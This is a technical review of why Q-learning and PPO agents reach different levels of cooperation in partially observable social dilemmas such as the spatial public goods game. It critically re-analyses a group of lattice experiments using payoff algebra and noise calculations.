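# Q-learning and suboptimal cooperation in partially observable social dilemmas

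## Social dilemmas, partial observability and the two families of learning algorithm

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do now, yet all do better if all cooperate. Researchers simulate these games with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the main example is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Several studies report that when each agent sees only part of the situation, agents trained with Q-learning stop at a middling level of cooperation, while those trained with policy-gradient methods cooperate more.

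Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) claimed in *LMFPPO-UBP* that Q-learning leads to suboptimal cooperation in a game on a lattice, and attributed this to Q-learning's trouble with long-term dependencies when agents see only part of the game. Other researchers point to exploration, meaning how often an agent tries actions that look inferior. But the evidence conflicts, since plain PPO often ends in full defection where Q-learning keeps up some cooperation. In simulated markets, Q-learning sellers also tend to cooperate with each other more than PPO sellers do, by keeping prices high.

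### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. But since R > P, both get less when they both defect than when they both cooperate. Game theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

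*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses the donation game, an especially simple social dilemma. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b, where b > c > 0, and defecting does nothing. So R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0. With b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Defecting saves a player exactly c, whatever the other player does.

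The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each cooperator pays 1 into a pool and defectors pay nothing. The rules then multiply the pool by an enhancement factor r and share it equally among all G members, defectors included. If the group has N cooperators, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: r · N / G − 1
- defector: r · N / G

A contributor therefore gets back r/G of the unit it contributes. With r = 4 and G = 5, it gets back 0.8 and loses 0.2, while each of the other four members gains 0.8. Each member gets 3 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, while a lone defector among four cooperators gets 3.2. When r exceeds G, a contributor gets back more than it put in within a single round, so the dilemma disappears. In the spatial version, which *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses, agents sit on a square grid. Each agent plays in five groups of five, one centred on itself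 and one on each of its four neighbours, and adds up the five payoffs.

In a single round of any of these games, a self-interested player defects. Repetition changes this because a player can base its next action on what the other did before. If a partner in the donation game copies the player's last action, defecting for ever earns 5 once and then nothing, whereas cooperating for ever earns 4 in every round. How much the later rounds count depends on the discount factor γ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a reward one step later (a reward two steps later gets γ², and so on). At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40, compared with 5 for defecting. Against a partner who always defects, however, defection is still the best reply. The repeated game therefore allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one a pair of learners reaches depends on how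 they learn and what they can see.

### What an agent may not see

The standard model of partial observability is the partially observable stochastic game. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) gave an early formal definition. The game has a set of agents and a set of possible world states. At each step, every agent receives an observation, and all agents choose actions simultaneously. The current state and everyone's actions determine each agent's own reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agents never receive the state itself. Partial observability means that an agent's input leaves out something that affects its rewards or what happens next.

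Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, describe the link between state and observation with a table that gives the probability that agent i receives observation o in state s. The table covers both noisy perception, where an agent sometimes mistakes one state for another, and hidden states, where there are fewer possible observations than states and different states look alike.

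A perfectly rational agent in such a game would keep a running estimate of the state and of what the other agents plan to do. This takes a great deal of computation, because the number of possible plans grows very fast with the length of the game. With two agents and five states, Bernstein's group ran out of memory after four steps, even with a method that discarded inferior plans. Most learners in social dilemma simulations need far less computation because, as Barfuss and Mann put it, they treat their observations as if they were the true states. Amato (2024), in *(A Partial Survey of) Decentralized, Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history of observations.

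Three quite different things can be missing from an agent's input, and studies that speak of partial observability do not always say which.

The other agents' past actions are one thing an agent in a social dilemma may be unable to observe. In a repeated donation game, only the record of play changes from round to round, so that record is the state. An agent that does not see it cannot reward cooperation or respond to defection.

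Agents may also be unable to see the condition of their environment. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built a game called Cleanup in which five agents collect apples from a field. The apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clear waste from an aquifer elsewhere on the map. Each agent sees only the 15 by 15 cells around it, so an agent that stays in the field may not see the waste that will stop the apples from growing. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defection is the best choice over a short horizon but causes damage later.

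The environment can also reveal what other agents did. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a donation game in which cooperation brings a large benefit in a productive state and a small one in a degraded state. Mutual cooperation leads to the productive state, and any defection leads to the degraded state. Each agent sees only the current state, but an agent that has just cooperated and finds the state degraded can infer that its partner defected.

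The last piece of missing information is that the other agents are learning. Most simulations use independent learners, where each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. This would be sound if the others behaved in fixed ways, because the agent would then face a single-agent problem with a hidden state, as Amato points out. But their behaviour changes as they learn, so the problem changes while the agent is solving it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect, in which any improvement by one agent changes the experience the others learn from. Even an agent that sees the whole board and all past moves lacks this information, unless it uses a learning-aware algorithm, which accounts for how its own actions change what the other agents learn. Independent PPO agents and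 Q-learners both lack it, so its absence alone cannot explain a gap between the two.

Partial observability does not always reduce cooperation. Barfuss and Mann found cases in which agents that could see only part of the environment's state overcame a social dilemma.

### Q-learning, the main value-based method

Value-based methods estimate the long-run value of each action and pick the highest. In the original form of Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out and analysed, the agent keeps a table with one number Q(o, a) for every observation o and action a. After it takes action a, receives a reward and sees the next observation o′, it changes one entry:

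Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α · [reward + γ · max Q(o′, ·) − Q(o, a)]

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action at o′. Each update moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards this target, so the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the newest experience.

Suppose an agent plays the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, sees both players' last actions, and learns with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both players have just cooperated, and in that row of the table the agent has a value of 30 for cooperating and 29 for defecting. It tries defection, its partner cooperates, and it earns 5. The next observation is "I defected, the other cooperated", and the best value in that row is 20, because this partner usually retaliates. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so although defection earned the highest payoff in the game, its value falls from 29 to 29 + 0.1 × (23 −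 29) = 28.4.

If the agent cannot see past actions, its table shrinks to a single row, with values of 30 for cooperating and 29 for defecting, and its observation never changes. The target for defecting against a cooperator becomes 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, and the entry for defection rises to 29.3. Had the agent cooperated, the target would have been 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31. The future term is 27 either way, so the targets differ only in the immediate payoff, which is higher for defection by c. This is the clearest case of hidden information hurting cooperation, and raising γ does not fix it.

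An agent that always took the greedy action (the one with the highest current value estimate) would never learn that it had undervalued another. The usual remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random among all actions with probability ε, the exploration rate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, since half of the random picks land on the greedy action. Some researchers, including Barfuss and Mann, use a smoother rule in which the probability of an action rises gradually with its estimated value.

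Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The agent must observe the true state, and the rewards and next state must follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. Social dilemma simulations usually violate several of these conditions at once. Hidden information prevents the agent from observing the true state, other learners change the probabilities as they adapt, and a low exploration rate means that some actions are rarely tried in some states. Delayed consequences violate none of the conditions. The update passes value back from each step to the one before, so delay slows learning but does not void the guarantee, and it cannot by itself explain a permanent shortfall.

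Tables become impractical when observations are as rich as a screen image. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its value for the action taken and the same kind of target as before, computed with an earlier copy of the weights. The method, called DQN (for deep Q-network), also stores the last million frames of experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. This breaks up runs of very similar moments and lets the network use each experience many times. The agent began with ε = 1 and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. A single Atari screen is itself a partial observation, since it does not show which way a ball is moving,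 so the network received the last four frames as input. Replay memory is more of a problem when several agents are learning in the same game, because old samples reflect how the other agents used to behave.

### Policy gradients, critics and PPO

A policy-gradient method has no need to rank actions by value. It keeps a policy, a set of adjustable parameters that yields a probability for each action given the observation, and nudges the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of that direction: the average, over a batch of experience, of

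∇ log π(a | o) · A

Here π(a | o) is the probability of the action taken, ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour at that point. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A policy-gradient learner therefore shifts gradually between actions, whereas an ε-greedy Q-learner switches abruptly from mostly one action to mostly the other when their Q-values cross.

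Computing an advantage requires an estimate of the usual long-run reward, which most implementations also learn. In an actor-critic method, the policy is the actor, and the critic, V(o), estimates the long-run reward to expect from observation o. The simplest advantage is reward + γ · V(o′) − V(o). If V(o) is 29 and reward + γ · V(o′) is 23, the advantage is −6 and the action becomes less likely. A critic makes the updates less noisy, but if it uses the same observation as the actor, it cannot provide information missing from that observation.

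PPO, which researchers usually run as an actor-critic method, discourages large policy updates. Such updates can ruin a policy, and the risk is greater because PPO takes several optimization steps on each batch of data. Schulman and colleagues therefore clip the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the objective. If an action had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond that. With a negative advantage, it is flat below 0.4. PPO uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped objectives, so a change that makes things worse still counts in full. Many versions add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, which encourages exploration as ε does in Q-learning.

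On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Clipping clearly makes learning more stable. However, each task had only one agent, and stable updates lead to a good policy only if the gradient points toward one.

In a one-round donation game, the reward gradient favours defection. If an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected reward is b·q − c·p. Raising p changes this by −c per unit, whatever q is. In a one-round public goods game the corresponding change is r/G − 1, which is negative in every social dilemma of this kind. A policy-gradient learner that follows its own reward accurately will therefore learn to defect, and a better learner will do so more reliably. The gradient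 can favour cooperation only if cooperating now brings later reward or someone changes the rewards.

In *PPO-ACT*, Yang and colleagues argue for PPO on two other grounds. They say that Q-tables grow unmanageably large, and that errors in value estimates lead value-based methods to settle on inferior behaviour, which PPO avoids by optimizing the policy directly. Table size matters little in small games. An agent with two actions that remembers one round of a two-player game needs a table of only eight numbers. The argument about errors is stronger, since a Q-learner acts directly on its value estimates. But PPO also learns a value function, and errors in it distort the advantage estimates used to update the policy. Neither argument gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate.

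### Strategies as tables

An agent that sees only the previous round of a two-player game can follow a memory-one strategy, a rule that chooses the next action from the previous round's actions alone. There are four possible previous rounds, so LaPorte and colleagues write such a strategy as a list of four probabilities of cooperating. If every entry is 0 or 1 there are sixteen strategies. The greedy actions of a Q-learner with this view of the game, read off row by row, are always one of the sixteen, which makes it possible to say what a Q-learner has learned and not only how often it cooperates. Four of them recur throughout the literature (C for cooperate, D for defect):

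| Strategy | Both cooperated | Agent cooperated, other defected | Agent defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects, then defects from then on. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. Equivalently, the agent repeats its action after one of the two higher payoffs, b or b − c, and switches after one of the two lower ones, which gives the strategy its name.

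The strategies that can cooperate differ most in how they respond to a mistake, and an exploring agent makes mistakes all the time. Suppose two players with the same strategy are cooperating and one defects once by accident. With grim trigger, both defect from the next round on. With tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move, and their average payoff drops to half of what it was under cooperation. With win-stay, lose-shift, both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. Geng and colleagues derive conditions under which learners stay with grim trigger or with win-stay, lose-shift, and find that a pair of learners does not stay with tit-for-tat.

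The agent's observations limit which strategies in this table it could learn. Tit-for-tat requires only the other player's last action. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift also require the agent's own last action, because their response to the other player's cooperation depends on whether the agent itself cooperated. An agent that observes nothing of the past can represent always defect or unconditional cooperation, but no strategy that reciprocates.

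### Three meanings of suboptimal cooperation

When researchers call a level of cooperation suboptimal, they may be comparing it with full cooperation, with the level another algorithm reaches, or with the level that would give the agent itself the most reward. The first comparison uses the group's interest as the standard. The second depends on which other algorithm the researchers chose and how they tuned it, and it is fair only if both algorithms had the same rewards and observations. Only the third shows whether a self-interested learner has fallen short of its own objective.

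These verdicts can conflict for the same behaviour. Suppose two agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and each cooperates at random half the time. Each earns 2 per round on average, which is worse for the group than the 4 each would earn under full cooperation. If PPO agents in the same game learn to always defect, they earn 0, so the random agents do better than the rival algorithm. But each random agent also cooperates too much for its own good, because it would earn 2.5 by never cooperating while its partner continued to cooperate half the time.

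If its partner instead plays tit-for-tat, the partner copies the agent's random choices one round late, so the agent again cooperates half the time and earns 2 on average. But it could earn 4 per round by always cooperating, so if it cares enough about future payoffs, it would do better by cooperating more. The cooperation rate and average payoff are the same in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them from a lattice plot of cooperation rates, or any other record of how often agents cooperate, unless we also know how the other agents respond.

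Geng and colleagues found an extreme case of agents cooperating against their own interest. Two Q-learners in a one-round donation game can settle into cooperating almost all the time, although each would get a higher payoff by defecting. This happens when they start with sufficiently optimistic value estimates and explore too little to correct them. With enough exploration, the cooperation disappears.

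## Lattice experiments that compare Q-learning with PPO

Five papers from one research group compare Q-learning with policy-gradient methods in the spatial public goods game. Zhaoqilin Yang and Youliang Tian of Guizhou University co-wrote all five. The papers use variations of one experimental design, so their agreement about Q-learning is weaker evidence than five independent results.

The experiments place 40,000 agents on a 200 by 200 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent chooses one action per round, which applies in all five of its groups. In the main comparisons, the upper half of the grid starts as defectors and the lower half as cooperators. Besides Q-learning and PPO, the researchers test an imitation method called the Fermi rule, in which an agent tends to copy a neighbour that has earned more.

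In *PPO-ACT*, Yang and colleagues blame the Q-table, arguing that its separate entries cannot represent how the behaviour of nearby agents is correlated. Q-learners therefore react late to changes around them, while PPO's critic carries information about payoffs across space and time. Their other explanation, from *LMFPPO-UBP*, is that Q-learning has trouble with long-term dependencies. The results contradict two predictions that follow from this explanation. PPO should cooperate more than Q-learning when both learn from the same rewards, and Q-learning should do well once cooperating is rewarded immediately, because an agent then needs no foresight to find the better action.

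### Results where cooperation is costly

*PPO-ACT* adds a training curriculum to PPO. Agents train for 1,000 iterations at an enhancement factor of r = 5.0, then continue at a lower r with their trained networks. At r = 4.0, this pretrained PPO reached 100% cooperation in the run that Yang and colleagues display. Q-learning kept fluctuating around 42%, and the Fermi rule ended at about 57%. PPO without the curriculum fell to complete defection within ten iterations.

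*LMFPPO-UBP* combines a PPO variant with a punishment for defectors. At r = 4.3, Yang and colleagues measured about 45% cooperation for Q-learning and 68% for the Fermi rule. Their PPO variant reached 100% within about 20 iterations with the punishment and 0% without it.

*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same result at r = 4.4 with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), in which the critic sees the whole grid during training. MAPPO ended in full defection unless the researchers added a bonus for local cooperation. Q-learning ended with slightly fewer cooperators than defectors.

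In all three comparisons, agents trained with the unmodified policy-gradient method cooperated less than Q-learners. They also earned less, because the average payoff per agent is 5 × (r − 1) times the cooperation rate. At r = 4.0, this gives 6.3 for the Q-learners and 0 for the plain PPO agents.

The displayed runs also make the modified methods look more reliable than they are. Over 50 runs at r = 4.0, the 95% confidence interval for pretrained PPO's average cooperation was 0.66 to 0.90. Yang and colleagues report that every run ended at either 0% or 100% cooperation, so the midpoint of 0.78 means that about 39 runs ended in full cooperation and 11 in full defection. At r = 3.0, their displayed run ends in full defection, which they attribute to the low return on cooperation. However, their interval of 0.48 to 0.76 implies that most runs ended in full cooperation.

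*TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for the welfare of the agent's neighbourhood. At r = 3.3, the paper shows a run that reaches full cooperation within 20 iterations, but the interval it reports for the same setting is 0.03 to 0.21, which corresponds to about 6 successful runs in 50. *PPO-ACT*, *LMFPPO-UBP* and *MAPPO-LCR* report no such intervals for Q-learning, because their 50-run statistics cover only the policy-gradient methods.

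### Cooperation starts to pay at r = 5

The behaviour of plain PPO follows from a short calculation. Switching to cooperation changes an agent's payoff by r/5 − 1 in each of its five groups, so its immediate payoff changes in total by

5 × (r/5 − 1) = r − 5

whatever the other agents do, and the social dilemma ends at r = 5.

In *PPO-ACT*, *TUC-PPO* and *MAPPO-LCR*, plain PPO switches at exactly this point, from complete defection below r = 5 to complete cooperation above it. *GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same switch with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a relative of PPO that scores an action against a set of sampled alternatives.

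At r = 5.0 itself, *LMFPPO-UBP* reports three different results for the same PPO variant without punishment: full cooperation, an average of 17.81%, and a confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.60. These are hard to reconcile as measurements of one quantity, but they matter little for the comparison. Neither action has a higher payoff at this value, so chance in the early rounds can decide the outcome.

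The switch at r = 5 also casts doubt on the claim that PPO handles long-term dependencies better. An agent that sees how many of its neighbours cooperated could in principle learn to cooperate only while they do, and a population of such agents might sustain cooperation below r = 5. The PPO agents in *TUC-PPO* saw this number and the cooperation rate of the whole grid, and their discount factor of 0.99 gave future rewards nearly full weight, but they still behaved as if only the immediate payoff mattered.

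Agents that share one policy network fail to find full cooperation because the policy gradient weights each agent's action by that agent's own payoff. At r = 4, an agent that switches to cooperation alone loses 1, whereas each agent would gain 15 if all switched together. The gradient estimate includes the loss from switching alone but not the gain from switching together, even though a change to the network changes every agent's behaviour.

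### How the successful variants changed the problem

The punishment in *LMFPPO-UBP* takes p from a defector's payoff for each of its four adjacent neighbours that cooperates. Yang and colleagues set p = 0.5 in their main experiments. An agent with N cooperating neighbours avoids a penalty of 0.5N by cooperating, so the switch now changes its payoff by

r − 5 + 0.5N.

At r = 4.3 this is −0.7 with no cooperating neighbours, −0.2 with one, and +0.3 with two. Since an untrained network picks its actions more or less at random, an agent starts with about two cooperating neighbours on average, and cooperating pays from the beginning. More generally, with two cooperating neighbours the change is positive when r exceeds 5 − 2p. This simple rule predicts roughly where Yang and colleagues found the threshold as they varied the punishment:

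| Punishment p | Cooperating pays above r = 5 − 2p | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The reported thresholds are all somewhat higher than the rule predicts, perhaps because some of the initial networks cooperate less than half the time. But the rule correctly predicts the direction and rough size of the effect without including anything about PPO. Yang and colleagues themselves credit the punishment with changing the incentives, and conclude that their PPO variant cannot overcome free-riding without it.

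The other half of the method is an extra input, the average action of an agent's four neighbours. This average is the number of cooperating neighbours divided by four, and the network already receives that number. The extra input therefore adds no information, and any benefit must come from making the network easier to train.

In *MAPPO-LCR*, the bonus is 3 × N/4, where N is the number of cooperators in the agent's central group, including the agent itself. The bonus changes the agent's incentive, although Yang and colleagues describe it as leaving the original game structure unaltered. An agent that switches to cooperation raises N by one and earns an extra 0.75, so its total reward changes by r − 4.25. Full cooperation appeared in their experiments from r = 4.4, slightly above the 4.25 threshold beyond which switching increases the agent's reward.

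Yang and colleagues found that the threshold stayed at r = 5 under MAPPO without the bonus, and that the main benefit was less variation between runs at that value. MAPPO's critic receives all 40,000 actions during training, although each agent still acts on a local view plus the grid's overall cooperation rate. If the obstacle were that the critic couldn't observe distant agents, giving it every agent's action should have moved the threshold.

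Pretrained PPO is different, because its reward at r = 4.0 is the ordinary payoff and every cooperating agent could gain 1 by defecting. The agents seem to have learned to cooperate in the first phase, when cooperating did not lower their payoff. They seem to have continued because they rarely tried defection afterward, not because they found cooperation better at r = 4.0. Yang and colleagues lowered the entropy bonus weight from 0.01 in the first phase to 0.001 in the second, and report that larger values disrupted the learned cooperation.

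For agents without this training history, a larger entropy bonus has the opposite effect. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang and colleagues found that their PPO variant without punishment began to cooperate at r = 4.6 with a bonus weight of 0.05 and at r = 4.5 with a weight of 0.1. The threshold at r = 5 therefore depends on how PPO is tuned. They saw a similar shift in MAPPO, and found that a large bonus slowed the approach to full cooperation above r = 5. They compare the bonus's effect to mutation in evolution. Randomness kept some agents cooperating at values of r that favor defection, and vice versa.

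When the researchers replaced Q-learning with PPO and changed nothing else, cooperation fell to zero. Each successful variant also changed the reward or the training history, and the researchers did not test Q-learning with those changes. These experiments therefore cannot show that replacing Q-learning with PPO raises cooperation in a social dilemma.

### Q-learning falls short even when cooperating pays

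Plain PPO clearly does better than Q-learning in one range. At r = 6, an agent gains 1 immediately by cooperating, and all PPO agents cooperate. *PPO-ACT*, *MAPPO-LCR* and *GRPO-GCC* all report cooperation below 60% among Q-learners. This is the clearest failure of Q-learning in these papers, because Q-learners fall short of full cooperation, cooperate less than PPO agents, and often act against their own immediate interest.

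Long-term dependencies are a poor explanation for the suboptimal cooperation, since the better action also gives a higher immediate reward. Exploration alone does not explain it either. If every agent had learned that cooperation is better, an ε-greedy population would cooperate at a rate of 1 − ε/2. A rate of 60% would require ε = 0.8, so agents would act at random four times out of five. With ε = 0.02, a typical value in lattice studies, the rate would be 99%. Unless the researchers used extreme exploration, many of their Q-learners must have ranked defection above cooperation.

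The results for Q-learning at different values of r suggest why. The table lists them from the five papers, alongside the corresponding results for PPO or the most closely related unmodified algorithm.

| r | Immediate change from cooperating | Q-learning cooperation | Plain policy-gradient cooperation | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −2.0 | about 30% | 0% | *GRPO-GCC* |
| 3.3 | −1.7 | under 40% | 0% | *TUC-PPO* |
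| 4.0 | −1.0 | about 42% | 0% | *PPO-ACT* |
| 4.3 | −0.7 | about 45% | 0% | *LMFPPO-UBP* |
| 4.4 | −0.6 | just under 50% | 0% | *MAPPO-LCR* |
| 5.0 | 0 | 55% | about half, on average | *TUC-PPO* |
| 6.0 | +1.0 | under 60% | 100% | *PPO-ACT* |

Under Q-learning, cooperation rises slowly with r and stays fairly close to a half throughout, with no jump at r = 5, where the incentive changes sign. Judged by their immediate payoff, the Q-learners cooperate too much below r = 5 and too little above it. Value estimates too noisy to tell the two actions apart would produce both errors, whereas a bias against cooperation would produce only the second.

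### Where the noise could come from

Twelve other agents affect an agent's payoff. It shares two groups with each of its four adjacent neighbours, two with each of its four diagonal neighbours, and one with each of the four agents two steps away in a straight line. If x is 1 when the agent cooperates and 0 when it defects, and A, D and F are the numbers of cooperators among the adjacent, diagonal and far agents, its payoff is

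(r/5) × (5x + 2A + 2D + F) − 5x.

At r = 6, an agent's payoff rises by 2 × 6/5 = 2.4 when one diagonal neighbour switches to cooperation, but by only 1 when the agent itself switches. Eight of the twelve other agents that affect its payoff are not adjacent to it, so a learner that sees all four adjacent actions still misses much of what determines its payoff.

An illustrative calculation shows how much damage this could do. Its assumptions are simpler than the real experiments. Suppose that r = 6, that each of the twelve others cooperates with probability ½ independently in every round, and that the agent ignores future rewards and tries both actions equally often. An agent that shares w groups contributes a variance of (w × 6/5)²/4 to the payoff. The squares of w add up to 36 over the twelve agents, so the standard deviation of the payoff is

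(6/5) × √(36/4) = 3.6.

The agent has to detect a difference of 1 between the payoffs of its two actions, which vary by 3.6 from round to round. Averaging many rounds would make this easy, but Q-learning with a constant learning rate α gives little weight to old payoffs. Each update multiplies the weight of all earlier payoffs by 1 − α, and the variance that remains in a table entry is α/(2 − α) times that of a single payoff. An entry is therefore as accurate as a plain average of 19 payoffs when α = 0.1, but of only 1.5 payoffs when α = 0.8.

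The learner compares two such entries. If their errors are roughly normal and independent, the estimated advantage of cooperating has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.2 when α = 0.1, or 4.2 when α = 0.8. The learner would then wrongly rank defection first about 20% of the time at the lower rate and 40% at the higher one. Running the simulation longer would not help, because old payoffs lose their weight as new ones arrive. This is why Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time.

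With α = 0.8, the same calculation gives cooperation rates of 17% at r = 3, 36% at r = 4, 50% at r = 5 and 60% at r = 6. The reported rates are higher at r = 3, but they rise similarly, without a jump. This resemblance is only suggestive, because it depends on a learning rate chosen for illustration. Real Q-learners also update their preferred action far more often than the other, which could raise or lower the calculated rates.

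If the agent could see its adjacent neighbours and had a separate table row for each number of cooperators among them, the eight agents out of view would still cause variation with a standard deviation of about 2.7. At α = 0.8, the error rate would fall only from 40% to 37%. Lowering α to about 0.014 would reduce it to 1%, even if the agent could not see its neighbours.

A shared network is trained on the same noisy payoffs but pools them across agents. Yang and colleagues state in *MAPPO-LCR* that all agents share the parameters of the policy network, and the formulas in the other papers also use a single set of parameters. If half of the 40,000 agents cooperate in a given round, the pooled data contain 20,000 payoffs from cooperation and 20,000 from defection. Under the assumptions above, the error in the estimated difference is 3.6 × √(2/20,000), or about 0.04. Neighbouring agents' payoffs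 overlap, so they are not fully independent, but even a fortyfold drop in the effective number of payoffs would leave an error of only about 0.2. A single round would be enough to find the sign of a difference of 1.

PPO and Q-learning also differ greatly in total experience. In the comparison shown in *TUC-PPO*, PPO ran for 1,000 iterations and Q-learning for 10,000. If one PPO network learns from every agent, it receives 40 million payoffs despite the shorter run, whereas a private Q-table receives 10,000.

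Pooling is also possible with Q-learning, since 40,000 agents could share a Q-network just as easily. There are also ways to reduce noise without pooling. Geng and colleagues give each Q-learner a private table but update it from a batch of interactions at a time, and averaging over a large enough batch would remove most of this noise.

### What the Q-learners could see

Checking this explanation would require knowing the Q-table's state definition, exploration rate and learning rate. *PPO-ACT*, *LMFPPO-UBP* and *MAPPO-LCR* give none of these, although they list the PPO settings in detail. Without the state definition, the role of partial observability is also unclear. PPO agents in *LMFPPO-UBP* and *MAPPO-LCR* observed their own last action, the number of nearby cooperators and the cooperation rate of the whole grid. If the Q-learners observed less, the two groups differed in information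 as well as algorithm.

The Q-learning agents may well have received less information, judging by what is common in this field. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a private table of four numbers whose only state was the agent's own last action. Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, used the same state in a public goods game on a 200 by 200 grid. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) and *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) also used this state. This state contains no information about the neighbours, so agents cannot reciprocate.

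The learning rates in this literature can be high enough for noise to matter. Mangold and colleagues used α = 0.75 and Xie and Szolnoki used α = 0.8, both with ε = 0.02 in their basic setups. There is no evidence that Yang's group used similar values, but such values would make the noise explanation plausible.

Mangold and colleagues also found that cooperation persisted as they raised the temptation to defect, whereas it quickly dies out under imitation rules. They suggest that agents learn that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. Their payoffs allow a simpler explanation. Cooperating with a defector earns 0, the same as mutual defection, so an agent surrounded by defectors has no reason to prefer defection. When they left most of the grid empty, many agents had no neighbours and chose at random, which pushed cooperation towards a half. A cooperation rate near a half can therefore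 mean that agents learned very little from their payoffs.

Xie and Szolnoki's results bear on another explanation from *PPO-ACT*, that biased value estimates cause Q-learning to make poor choices. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates as its target. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two tables, one to choose the best next action and the other to value it. When Xie and Szolnoki held agents' reputations fixed, ordinary Q-learning cooperated slightly more than double Q-learning in some settings. Reducing the bias therefore did not reliably raise cooperation, but this result may not carry over to the plain game because reputation also affects the payoffs in their model. They also saw some agents flip continually between cooperation and defection, and no large clusters of cooperators, both of which noisy estimates would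 produce.

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed Q-learners on a 50 by 50 grid, where each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with k neighbours and could see how many of them cooperated. Each agent's Q-table had one row for each possible number of cooperating neighbours. The researchers used α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. With one neighbour, agents defected almost all the time and cooperated only when they explored. Cooperation peaked at k = 3 and then declined as k rose to 12. At k = 12, agents kept switching between actions and formed no stable policy. Even at the peak, the average agent valued defection above cooperation in every row of its table.

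On a lattice, Q-learning can end in near-total defection even with an informative state and a low learning rate, so it does not consistently settle at an intermediate level of cooperation.

Ku and colleagues interpret the decline beyond three neighbours as information overload. But k sets both how many neighbours an agent sees and how many it plays with. With twelve partners, an agent's own action is a small part of what each partner observes, so partners have less reason to respond to it, which makes cooperation based on reciprocity harder regardless of what the agent can see. An experiment on information alone would keep the number of partners fixed and vary only the rows of the table.

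### The missing experiments

A few more runs on the 200 by 200 grid could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful run would give all 40,000 agents a shared Q-network with the same inputs as PPO. If noise in private Q-tables is the problem, the agents should switch from defection to cooperation near r = 5, as they do under PPO. If value-based learning itself is the obstacle, as Yang and colleagues argue, cooperation should still reach only an intermediate level.

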